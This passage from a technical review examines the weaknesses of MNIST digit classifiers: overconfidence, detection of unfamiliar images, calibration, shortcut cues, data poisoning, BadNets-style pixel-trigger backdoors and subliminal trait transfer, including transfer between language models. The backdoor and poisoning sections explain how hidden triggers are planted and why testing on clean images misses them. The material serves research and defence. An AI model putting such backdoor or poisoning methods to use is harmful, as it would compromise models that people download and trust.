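3. The digit with the largest slope s_k eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other digit keeps growing.
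4. As the lead grows, softmax gives that digit a probability ever closer to 1.

The proof requires one digit to have the largest slope. This is true for almost every x unless two digits have identical weights in the final region, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

MNIST pixels can't exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images. Hein and colleagues tested how much protection this limit gives. They multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that made an MNIST network 99.9% confident, and the median factor was only 1.5. They then moved the pixel values back into the allowed range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images.

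Radial basis function networks, by contrast, give all ten digits nearly equal scores when an image is far from every stored pattern. Hein and colleagues prove that the probability of each digit then approaches 10%.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The simplest way to add a "none of these" answer is to reject any image for which the network's confidence is below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that this works better than the raw confidence values suggest. Its MNIST network had an average confidence of 91% on one kind of random noise, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher.

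They measured detection with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen digit gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar image. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. The MNIST network scored 96% against handwritten characters from Omniglot, 85% against the printed letters of notMNIST, and 90% against the noise.

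AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but anyone using a detector has to choose one. A second measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of real digits.

Hein and colleagues tried to improve detection by training on outliers. Half of each batch consisted of digits and half of blurred noise, some of it made by scrambling the pixels of training images. The network had to spread its probability evenly over the ten digits whenever it received noise. In the stronger version, a PGD attack first changed each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible. The table compares this version with ordinary training:

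| Test images | Confidence, ordinary | AUROC, ordinary | FPR95, ordinary | Confidence, outlier-trained | AUROC, outlier-trained | FPR95, outlier-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | – | – | 98.6% | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 65.4% | 97.2% | 12.1% | 23.9% | 99.8% | 0.3% |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 82.1% | 88.3% | 37.4% | 75.2% | 91.2% | 31.3% |
| Noise | 46.3% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
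| Noise attacked to raise confidence | 100.0% | 3.1% | 100.0% | 16.2% | 99.2% | 4.2% |

The AUROC of 3.1% means the ordinary network was almost always more confident in attacked noise than in a real digit. Outlier training fixed this, made images of clothes easy to reject, and raised the error rate on digits only from 0.51% to 0.66%.

Letters remained difficult to reject. Some can't be told apart from digits, since a handwritten O may look exactly like a 0, but training on noise also does little to help a network recognize strokes that form the wrong shape. The threshold rejects 500 of the 10,000 test digits, although the outlier-trained network misclassifies only 66, and it still accepts almost a third of the letters.

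Another option is to add an eleventh class for everything that isn't a digit. Nguyen and colleagues filled this class with their unrecognisable images, retrained the network, searched for new images that fooled it, and added those too. After 15 rounds, the eleventh class made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

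*TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, 2025) reports better results with an eleventh class whose contents change throughout training. The class starts with random noise. After each pass through the data, a second network generates images meant to fit each class, and those on which the classifier is unusually uncertain are added to the eleventh. The finished classifier put 89.5% of Fashion-MNIST images in the eleventh class, compared with 23.4% when that class contained only the original noise. It also put at least 98.3% of photographs there and classified 99.1% of digits correctly.

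These results are consistent with the earlier failure because Suhail and colleagues used existing collections of images, while Nguyen and colleagues searched each new network for weaknesses.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an extra class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar images that arrive later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

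A basic objection to confidence thresholds is that low confidence means the network is unsure which digit to choose, not that the image isn't a digit. A badly written 4 that could be a 9 should get low confidence, yet it belongs in the dataset. A letter may get high confidence because it has the features that separate one digit from the others. No threshold can then accept the 4 and reject the letter.

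Unfamiliar digits are a good test of this objection because they share their strokes and framing with the familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5. A detector based on distances between the network's internal features had an AUROC of 89.2% and an FPR95 of 44.3% against the digits 6 to 9. In one example, the network classified an 8 as a 3, although the image's features were closer to those of a 2.

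Training on outliers can also make a network reject images it should classify. Li and colleagues found that it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. Accuracy could fall in the same way on tilted or noisy digits, which a classifier should ideally still read.

### Density models

Density models, which learn how likely each possible image is under the training data, can fail completely at recognising unfamiliar images, even though they seem well suited to it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on Fashion-MNIST and measured likelihood in bits per pixel, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. Clothes from the test set averaged 2.958 bits and MNIST digits averaged 1.833. Over 784 pixels, that is a difference of 882 bits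 in favour of the digits, which the model had never been trained on. Two other types of density model also rated digits as more likely than clothes.

The main reason seems to be that digits are simpler images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) shows that simple images consistently get high likelihoods and complex ones low likelihoods, whatever they depict. Correcting the likelihood for an image's complexity made detection much more reliable. The failure need not occur in reverse. A model trained on digits may easily reject clothes but have more trouble with images even simpler than digits, such as a nearly blank page.

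Li and colleagues add that a detector must compare how likely an image is under the training data with how likely it would be if it came from somewhere else, and the training data contain no information about the second likelihood. ABS might have a similar weakness, since its modified softmax also depends on how well a model of digits fits the image. The test by Schott and colleagues started only from noise.

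### Does confidence match accuracy?

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the digits it classifies with 90% confidence, for example, it should get about 90% right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

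Suppose a classifier gives 800 answers with an average confidence of 99%, of which 98% are right, and 200 answers with an average confidence of 80%, of which 60% are right. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.048. A useless classifier can do well on this measure. If the ten digits were equally common, a classifier that always gave each of them 10% would be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, because it averages the squared differences between the ten probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true digit and 0 for the rest).

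*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compares several methods using both measures. Its MNIST tests use a LeNet and digits rotated or shifted by increasing amounts. One method, temperature scaling, divides all ten scores by a constant chosen on held-out digits. Dividing by 2 reverses the doubling in the first table and lowers the confidence from 97.8% to 69%, without changing the answer.

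Temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary test digits, but not when the digits were shifted. Under large shifts, nearly every other method except the unmodified network had a better Brier score. Temperature scaling uses a constant chosen for clean digits, which doesn't adjust when the images change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same problem with satellite pictures, where the calibration error under heavy cloud was 0.403 with temperature scaling and 0.400 without it.

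An ensemble's confidence can fall on an unfamiliar image, because its members may predict different digits. If three networks each assign a probability of 97% to a different digit, averaging their outputs gives each of those digits only about 33%. Ovadia and colleagues used ensembles of ten networks.

Bayesian methods get a similar effect by treating the weights as uncertain. Ovadia and colleagues tested a variational version, in which each weight has a bell curve of plausible values instead of a single value. They drew 300 sets of weights for each prediction and averaged the results. This network was the least accurate on ordinary digits, but it had by far the best Brier score under large shifts and was less often confidently wrong. It also gave lower confidence on notMNIST letters, where most other methods gave high confidence.

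The advantage did not extend to photographs, on which ensembles did best. But the evidence for ensembles is mixed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites research in which ensembles were no better calibrated than the individual models in them.

Disagreement between sampled networks can also serve as a detection score. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), the best score of this kind had an AUROC of only 73.5% when a Fashion-MNIST classifier was given Japanese characters. Li and colleagues point out that the disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, because more data reduce uncertainty about the weights. In their experiment with photographs, detection got worse as they added familiar training images.

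A classifier can also indicate uncertainty by returning a set of possible digits, large enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. That rate is guaranteed only if new images come from the same source as those used to choose the size of the sets. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests this on MNIST with a target rate of 80%. When the researchers chose the size using clean digits, then altered the test images and added strong noise, the sets contained the correct digit only 72% of the time.

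## Misleading cues and tampered examples in the training data

A classifier learns whatever cues predict the labels in its training images, including cues unrelated to the shape of a digit. These unrelated cues are called shortcuts, and they may stop predicting the label after training. MNIST's plain images contain few shortcuts, so researchers add their own and check which cues a network uses.

### Coloured digits

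The best-known example is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They sorted the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and switched a random 25% of the labels. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training group and 90% in the other. In the test images the colour matched only 10% of the time, so a classifier that relied on colour alone would be wrong on 90% of them.

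These percentages determine how well each cue can do on its own:

| Rule | First training group | Second training group | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Use only the shape, recognising every digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Using both cues gives no higher training accuracy than using colour alone. Across the two training groups, colour is right 85% of the time (odds of 5.7 to 1) and shape is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1). When they disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time (odds of 5.7 to 3), so the best rule for the training images always follows colour.

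Arjovsky and colleagues compared standard training with their own method, invariant risk minimisation:

| Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard, with the colour removed | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The standard network did far worse than guessing on the test images. Its training accuracy was above the 85% achievable from colour alone, so it had probably memorised some individual images as well. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) finds that the internal features of a network trained in the standard way form two clusters, one for each colour.

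### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation aims to make a network rely on cues that are equally reliable in every training group. Suppose a network gives each image a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other. If it uses only colour, the size of score that best reflects the evidence is ln 4 (1.39) in the group where colour is right 80% of the time and ln 9 (2.20) in the group where it is right 90% of the time, so no single size suits both. If it uses only shape, which is right 75% of the time in each group, the best size is ln 3 (1.10) in both.

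The method turns this difference into a penalty. If Φ is the network's score and L_e its average loss on group e, training minimises

Σ_e [ L_e(Φ) + λ · (∂L_e(w · Φ)/∂w)² ], with the derivative taken at w = 1

The factor w scales all the scores together. If changing w would lower the loss in either group, its derivative with respect to w isn't zero, and the network receives a penalty weighted by λ. A network that uses only shape can avoid the penalty in both groups at once, unlike one that uses only colour.

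The method needs training images sorted into groups in which the shortcut varies. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds that the method's benefit over standard training grows when the groups differ more.

Much of the advantage disappeared in a more careful comparison by two of the method's inventors. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, gave each method 20 random combinations of training settings and chose among them in three ways. These were the accuracies on digits with reversed colours:

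| Images used to choose the settings | Standard training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training groups | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training group in turn, left out of training | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images with reversed colours | 30.0% | 65.2% |

On held-out images from the training groups, a network that relies on colour is about 85% accurate, while one that ignores it can't exceed 75%. Choosing the settings by accuracy on those images therefore rejects the networks the method is meant to produce. The method did well only when the settings were chosen using images like those in the final test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard that as a valid comparison, since anyone with such images could train on them.

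*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) later repeated the experiment and reported similar results. Choosing settings on the training groups gave 10.3% accuracy for standard training and 10.0% for invariant risk minimisation. Choosing them on data with reversed colours raised these figures to 24.1% and 49.8%, neither of which is better than guessing between two classes.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tested nine methods on seven datasets, five of which were not based on MNIST. However they chose the settings, no method's average accuracy exceeded that of standard training by more than one percentage point. *ERM++* (2023) later outperformed the specialised methods on the same collection by tuning standard training more thoroughly.

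Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that a network can sometimes satisfy the penalty while still using colour, because the penalty checks only whether changing all the scores together would help. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, one for shape and one for colour. In one example, shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training sets and 10% in the test set. The test loss is 0.18 for a classifier that uses only shape, 0.28 after standard training, and 0.38 with the penalty. All three give the same answers because shape is the stronger cue, but the penalty makes the classifier's confidence less reliable.

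Invariant risk minimisation can work on Coloured MNIST, but to choose its settings, users need to know how the link between colour and label will change. Someone who knows this can remove the colour instead, which gave higher accuracy in the original experiment.

### Preference for simple cues

Colour is the more accurate cue in Coloured MNIST, so the experiment can't show whether networks also prefer it because it is simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this using images with a digit above a photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. A classifier could use the digit, the photograph or both.

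Shah and colleagues tested four standard photograph networks on images that each contained a digit and a photograph, and all four reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the digit in each test image with one drawn at random and left the photograph in place, the networks did no better than guessing. Replacing the photographs instead left the answers unchanged and hardly affected the output scores. The networks had learned nothing useful from the photographs, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

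One objection is that ignoring the photograph did not lower accuracy, because the digit was still slightly more reliable. Shah and colleagues answered this with artificial data. Each example contained one simple feature, a number for which a single threshold separated the two classes, and many complex features, numbers for which the classes alternated across seven bands. They made the simple feature uninformative in 10% of examples, so a classifier using it alone could reach only 95% accuracy, while one using any of the complex features could reach 100%.

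Fully connected networks still used only the simple number and got about 95% of the test examples right. When trained without it, the same networks learned the complex numbers and reached 100%, so they had enough capacity and examples to do so. The preference for simple cues had lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points, even on test examples from the same source as the training data.

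This preference may also contribute to other weaknesses. Shah and colleagues searched for one small change that would fool a network on many of the combined images, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit. A network that uses both parts should be harder to fool, because an attacker would have to change both. It should also become less confident when the digit and photograph disagree, but these networks did not. The link to ordinary datasets is less certain, because real images rarely divide cleanly into a simple cue and a complex one.

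The usual defences didn't help much. An ensemble of separately trained networks also failed to use the complex cues, because every member relied on the same simple one. Adversarial training made the networks combine the available simple cues, but they still didn't use the complex ones. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021), however, lists overcoming simplicity bias among the tasks on which adversarial training was effective.

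Later experiments extended the test to ten classes by pairing each digit with one kind of CIFAR-10 photograph. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) again finds that networks rely mainly on the digit. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a training penalty to make networks use the photograph as well.

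### Wrong labels

Networks can tolerate many wrong labels if the mistakes are random. A quarter of the labels in Coloured MNIST are wrong, yet the network trained without colour matched 73.0% of the test labels, which have the same error rate. If a network identifies the correct class in a share a of the images, it should match about 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) of these labels. Setting this equal to 0.73 gives a = 0.96, so the network identified the correct class in about 96% of the images. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by about three to one for every digit. The few accidental label errors in MNIST should do even less harm.

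An attacker can do more damage by concentrating the wrong labels on one class. Ten per cent of the MNIST training set is 6,000 images, about as many as there are of any single digit, so an attacker who controlled that share could mislabel nearly every example of one digit. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites earlier research in which an attacker controlled 10% of the data in a system trained by many users, and the system then misclassified the chosen class 99% of the time. This attack is easy to notice because accuracy on that class collapses in any test with correctly labelled images.

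Tampering is harder to find when the labels are right, because checking them can't reveal it. Tao and colleagues study attacks that slightly change the training images and leave every label correct. In their simplest model, each example has one strong feature and many weak ones that also help to predict the class. The attacker reverses the weak features, so a classifier trained on the altered data learns to associate them with the wrong class and does badly on normal data. Removing suspicious images discards correctly labelled examples, and if the attacker has changed every image, none are left to train on.

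Tao and colleagues propose adversarial training as a defence. If the attacker changed each pixel by at most 0.1, every original image lies within 0.1 of its altered version. A network that gives the right answer for every image within 0.1 of the altered version must therefore also be right about the original. Tao and colleagues prove more generally that the average loss on the original data can't exceed the worst-case loss on the altered data, provided that training allows for changes at least as large as the attacker's.

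The defender usually doesn't know the attacker's budget. The guarantee doesn't hold if the training budget is too small, and it is too weak to be useful if the budget is too large. In tests on photographs, adversarial training recovered much of the accuracy that six attacks had removed.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a classifier give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever an image contains a particular mark. To create one, the attacker adds marked copies of some training images and gives them the wrong label. The network still learns to read normal digits, but it also learns to follow the mark instead of the digit's shape. Normal test images lack the mark, so they don't trigger this shortcut.

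Gu and colleagues added tampered images to the MNIST training data so that a convolutional network would classify ordinary digits accurately but misclassify digits carrying a small mark. One of their marks was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is blank in ordinary MNIST images. A user who paid someone else to train the network, or downloaded a finished one, would not detect the tampering by checking its accuracy on ordinary images.

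In one version of the attack, the mark made the network read each digit as the next one up, so a marked 3 became a 4. On clean images, its average error rate was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an ordinary network of the same design. On marked images, it gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time. In another version, the mark made the network misread only one digit, always as the same other digit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs, and the mark failed at most 0.09% of the time. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the ordinary network's.

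A backdoor works with the same pixel on nearly every image and requires no further calculation. In Schott and colleagues' tests, an attacker without one had to change a median of nine pixels, chosen separately for each image.

Testing on clean images can't reveal a backdoor, because the network classifies those images normally. Looking inside the network sometimes helps. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that responded specifically to the mark. They found no such filters in a backdoored traffic-sign network, but three groups of units in a later layer were active only when the mark was present. They identified those groups by comparing clean images with marked ones, which a user who doesn't know the mark can't do.

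Searching for the mark is feasible only if the mark is very simple. A tester could brighten each of the 784 pixels in turn and look for one that changes the classifier's answer on many images. But there are 306,936 possible two-pixel marks, and vastly more possible larger patterns.

**Removal.** Blanking the corners of every image would disable a mark placed there without affecting the digit, but it wouldn't help against a mark elsewhere. A more general approach is to retrain the network on clean data. Gu and colleagues tested this by adapting a backdoored classifier for US traffic signs to Swedish ones, retraining only its fully connected layers:

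| Swedish sign classifier | Clean signs | Marked signs |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from an ordinary network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Adapted from a backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

After retraining, the mark no longer reliably controlled the answer, but it still reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary network. Retraining had left the earlier layers unchanged, including the units that detected the mark. An attacker could strengthen those units in advance, which made the backdoor more damaging after retraining but lowered accuracy on clean signs. Training a network from scratch on trusted data avoids the problem, but many people download finished networks because they can't afford to train their own.

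### Learning to read digits from noise

A network can also pick up an ability from training data that appears unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their digit experiment, a teacher network learns to classify MNIST digits, and a student network learns from the teacher's outputs on other images. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student reached more than 50% accuracy on the MNIST test set, where guessing would give about 10%.

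Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with this design:

1. Create two identical networks with the same random starting weights. Each has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning.
2. Train the teacher on MNIST in the usual way, using only its ten digit outputs.
3. Show both networks 60,000 images of random noise, and train the student to match the teacher's three extra outputs.
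4. Test the student on real digits, using its ten digit outputs.

The student received no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs in training. Its accuracy still averaged 55.28%, with runs ranging from 26.31% to 76.04%.

This is possible because the student and teacher start with identical weights. The teacher's training never adjusts the weights of its three extra outputs, so those outputs change only because the earlier layers change. To match them, the student has to change its own earlier layers in a similar way. The student's digit outputs started the same as the teacher's, so they can then make some use of the new features.

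Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested this explanation by making the two networks less alike. When they drew new random weights for the output layer so that the networks no longer shared it, the student's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 9.3%. It also fell steadily towards chance as they moved the teacher's starting weights further from the student's. Sharing starting weights isn't enough if training then moves the teacher too far away. With a high learning rate, one teacher still classified 94.8% of digits correctly, but its student classified only 10.4% correctly.

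Another test used several teachers with different starting weights and averaged their extra outputs. With five teachers, the student's accuracy dropped to 19.8%, even though the averaged outputs carried about as much information about the digits as a single teacher's. The outputs evidently have to fit the student's starting weights as well as carry information about the digits.

In the language-model version, a teacher told to be obsessed with cats writes number sequences, and a student trained on them sometimes starts to favour cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that capabilities and backdoors can also spread between language models this way. The cause may differ from the one in digit networks. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the language-model effect to LoRA, a common way to adapt a model by training a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering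 Vector Distillation* attributes it to a fixed shift in the model's internal values. A digit student that could change only its biases, and so could make only such shifts, stayed close to 10% accuracy.

Inspecting the training images is no defence in the digit experiment, because they are only noise. Kitkana and Arora tried discouraging the student from changing its outputs too much early in training, a method that had reduced the effect in small language models. The student still reached 48.97% accuracy on digits. Removing the part of each training step that also improved digit reading stopped the effect completely. The student then had 10.14% accuracy on digits but matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. However, calculating that part required labelled digits, so a defender would already have to know which ability to look for.

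## Which findings carry over to larger image classifiers

The main weaknesses of MNIST classifiers also appear in networks that classify photographs, but their severity differs greatly, and adversarial training has opposite effects on corrupted digits and corrupted photographs. Most comparisons use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, whose images are larger than MNIST's. An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels square and consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. Networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, usually take images 224 pixels square, or 150,528 numbers.

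### Weaknesses that digits and photographs share

Adversarial examples require even smaller changes to photographs than to digits. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 95% to 2% when the attacker could make an L2 change of 0.25. Fooling the standard MNIST network that Schott and colleagues tested took a median L2 change of 1.1.

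Adversarial training is still the main defence. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared it with JPEG compression and automatic denoising, which are both meant to remove an attacker's changes from an image. Across three image datasets at four sizes each, adversarial training gave the most robust network in 11 of the 12 cases. Newer defences may build on it instead of replacing it. The add-on described in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, raises robust accuracy further but slightly lowers clean accuracy.

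Networks of both kinds can also be confident about images that people can't recognise. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by Golan and colleagues. They searched for images that two networks would confidently put in different classes. When both networks had been adversarially trained, people often couldn't tell what the images showed.

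Reznik and colleagues ran a similar test on four robust ImageNet networks. They used an image generator trained on ImageNet, to keep the images recognisable, and collected 1,008 images on which two of the networks disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels, ten to an image. Each network matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), so none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two networks.

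A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3%. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, since these images were designed to make robust networks disagree. Still, the gap resembles the mismatch on redrawn digits.

### Robust accuracy on photographs

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used the same training method on both datasets, and it worked much better on digits. On CIFAR-10 it also lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 on MNIST. For more recent results, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyses RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The table shows its top entries as of July 2026 below the 2017 results:

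| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2017 | 0.3 (about 77/255) | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2017 | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, leaderboard | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, leaderboard | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so unlisted networks may do better. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is probably larger than it looks, because AutoAttack tends to find more mistakes than the PGD attack used in 2017.

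Making a network robust still substantially lowers its accuracy on clean photographs. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, although some of their advantage over robust networks comes from better designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet.

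The 2017 figures of 89% and 46% also understate the difference between digits and photographs, because the attacker could change each MNIST pixel almost ten times as much. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47% at a budget of 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. The last figure is hardly better than guessing, and 32/255 is less than half the usual MNIST budget. At 8/255, even an undefended MNIST network can classify more than 90% of digits correctly.

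### Why digits are easier to defend

Ink and blank paper in MNIST usually differ by the full range from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.3 can't make them equal. Details in a photograph often depend on much smaller differences. Suppose neighbouring pixels of 0.45 and 0.50 mark the edge of a cat's ear. With a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, an attacker can raise the first to 0.481 and lower the second to 0.469, which reverses the edge. A brightness threshold between the two original values doesn't protect the edge, because the attacker can push at least one pixel across it.

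The blank background also helps, because the Mądry network's thresholds block small changes there. In a photograph, nearly every pixel has an intermediate value that an attacker can raise or lower, and a network that ignored all small differences would miss real details.

Adversarial training more than doubled mistakes on corrupted digits, but Mu and Gilmer note that it "dramatically improves" accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. The same thresholds may explain the difference. On digits, they fail when fog or extra brightness lightens the background. A network trained on photographs can't rely on them, so it has to become robust in some other way, which seems to be more widely useful.

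The two benchmarks contain different corruptions, which could explain part of the reversal. This difference is unlikely to explain all of it, because seven of MNIST-C's 15 corruptions are adapted from the photograph benchmark. Those seven include brightness, fog and impulse noise, which were among the most damaging to adversarially trained digit networks.

ABS relies on the simplicity of digits in a different way, because it has to redraw the image. A short code can describe most handwritten 3s, but photographs of dogs vary far more in pose, lighting and background. This is probably why ABS reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the settings used for MNIST, classifying one ImageNet picture would take 8 million trial drawings, 8,000 for each of the 1,000 classes. Schott and colleagues suggest faster and better generative models as a remedy.

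### How close the decision boundary is

A decision boundary is the set of images on which a network's two highest scores are equal, so crossing it changes the answer. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* measures how many different directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each test image, the method works like this:

1. Find the smallest L2 change that makes the network answer wrongly.
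2. Find the smallest such change at right angles to the first, so that it isn't partly the same change again.
3. Keep going, with each new change at right angles to all the earlier ones.

The decision boundary was much further from the images on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With an L2 change of 2, the adversarially trained MNIST network still classified 69.0% of digits correctly, while its CIFAR-10 counterpart classified only 2.7% of photographs correctly. The search also found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits, but reached its limit of 50 for every photograph.

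Part of this difference comes from the limits on pixel values, which rule out many changes to a digit, rather than from anything the networks learned. When the researchers randomly combined the first six directions for the ordinary MNIST network, 90% of the combinations could have reached the boundary only with pixel values outside the allowed range.

Other results were similar on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance to the boundary increased only gradually from one direction to the next, which is evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, isolated pockets. Adversarial training pushed the boundary further from the images on both datasets, although the boundary stayed more curved on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 along the directions the search found.

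### The effect of image size

If many small changes add up, larger images should be easier to attack because they have more pixels to change. MNIST and ImageNet differ in much more than image size, so comparing them can't test this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank the same pictures to several sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels square, and trained separate networks on each size. They then measured how large a change it took to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

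The reported mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between the smallest and largest pictures. For the most robust network at each size, the table converts it into the typical (root-mean-square) change per value and the total L2 change.

| Pictures | Typical change per value, 64 pixels | Typical change per value, 400 pixels | L2 change, 64 pixels | L2 change, 400 pixels |
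|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.026 | 0.007 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.018 | 0.008 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Larger images are easier to attack in the sense that each pixel value needs to change less, which makes the attack harder to see. But the total L2 change is greater, so larger images would seem harder to attack under a fixed L2 budget.

The small size of MNIST images probably helps protect classifiers trained on them from faint changes, but this study didn't test digits. An earlier experiment enlarged MNIST images by copying each pixel into a block of identical pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that experiment inconclusive because its setting was so simple.

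The cause of the size effect is also uncertain. Some theorems show that when images have many pixels, almost every image must be close to a decision boundary if each class is spread widely enough over the space of possible images. In the three collections, each class occupied a tiny and shrinking part of that space, so the theorems no longer guaranteed this, yet attacks still became easier. The geometry of large images, the pictures themselves and the design of the networks remain possible explanations.

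### The dispute over MNIST as a testbed

Critics argue that MNIST is too easy and that defences which work on it, such as rounding the pixels, may fail on photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues add that most experiments on robustness use very small images, from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and so can't show what happens as images get larger.

In 2018, Schott and colleagues answered the first complaint with a stricter definition of solving MNIST: a network must classify at least 99% of unaltered images correctly and be fooled only by changes that make the digit start to look like another one. They concluded that no network had yet achieved this.

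Mu and Gilmer defend MNIST because researchers can try out ideas on it quickly. Researchers can also examine a highly robust network trained on MNIST, which is how they found the brightness thresholds. Networks trained on photographs are not yet that robust. The leading networks in RobustBench still fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs and more than a third of attacked ImageNet ones.

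A defence that fails on MNIST may still work on photographs, so failure on MNIST is not enough to rule it out. For example, adversarial training makes networks worse at handling corrupted images on MNIST-C but not on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and colleagues' advice on testing defences applies to every dataset, but it is easier to follow on MNIST because attacks there take little computation. A tester can run long attacks, try many starting points and sometimes do an exact search. Even a careful test on MNIST, however, supports a claim only about digits.

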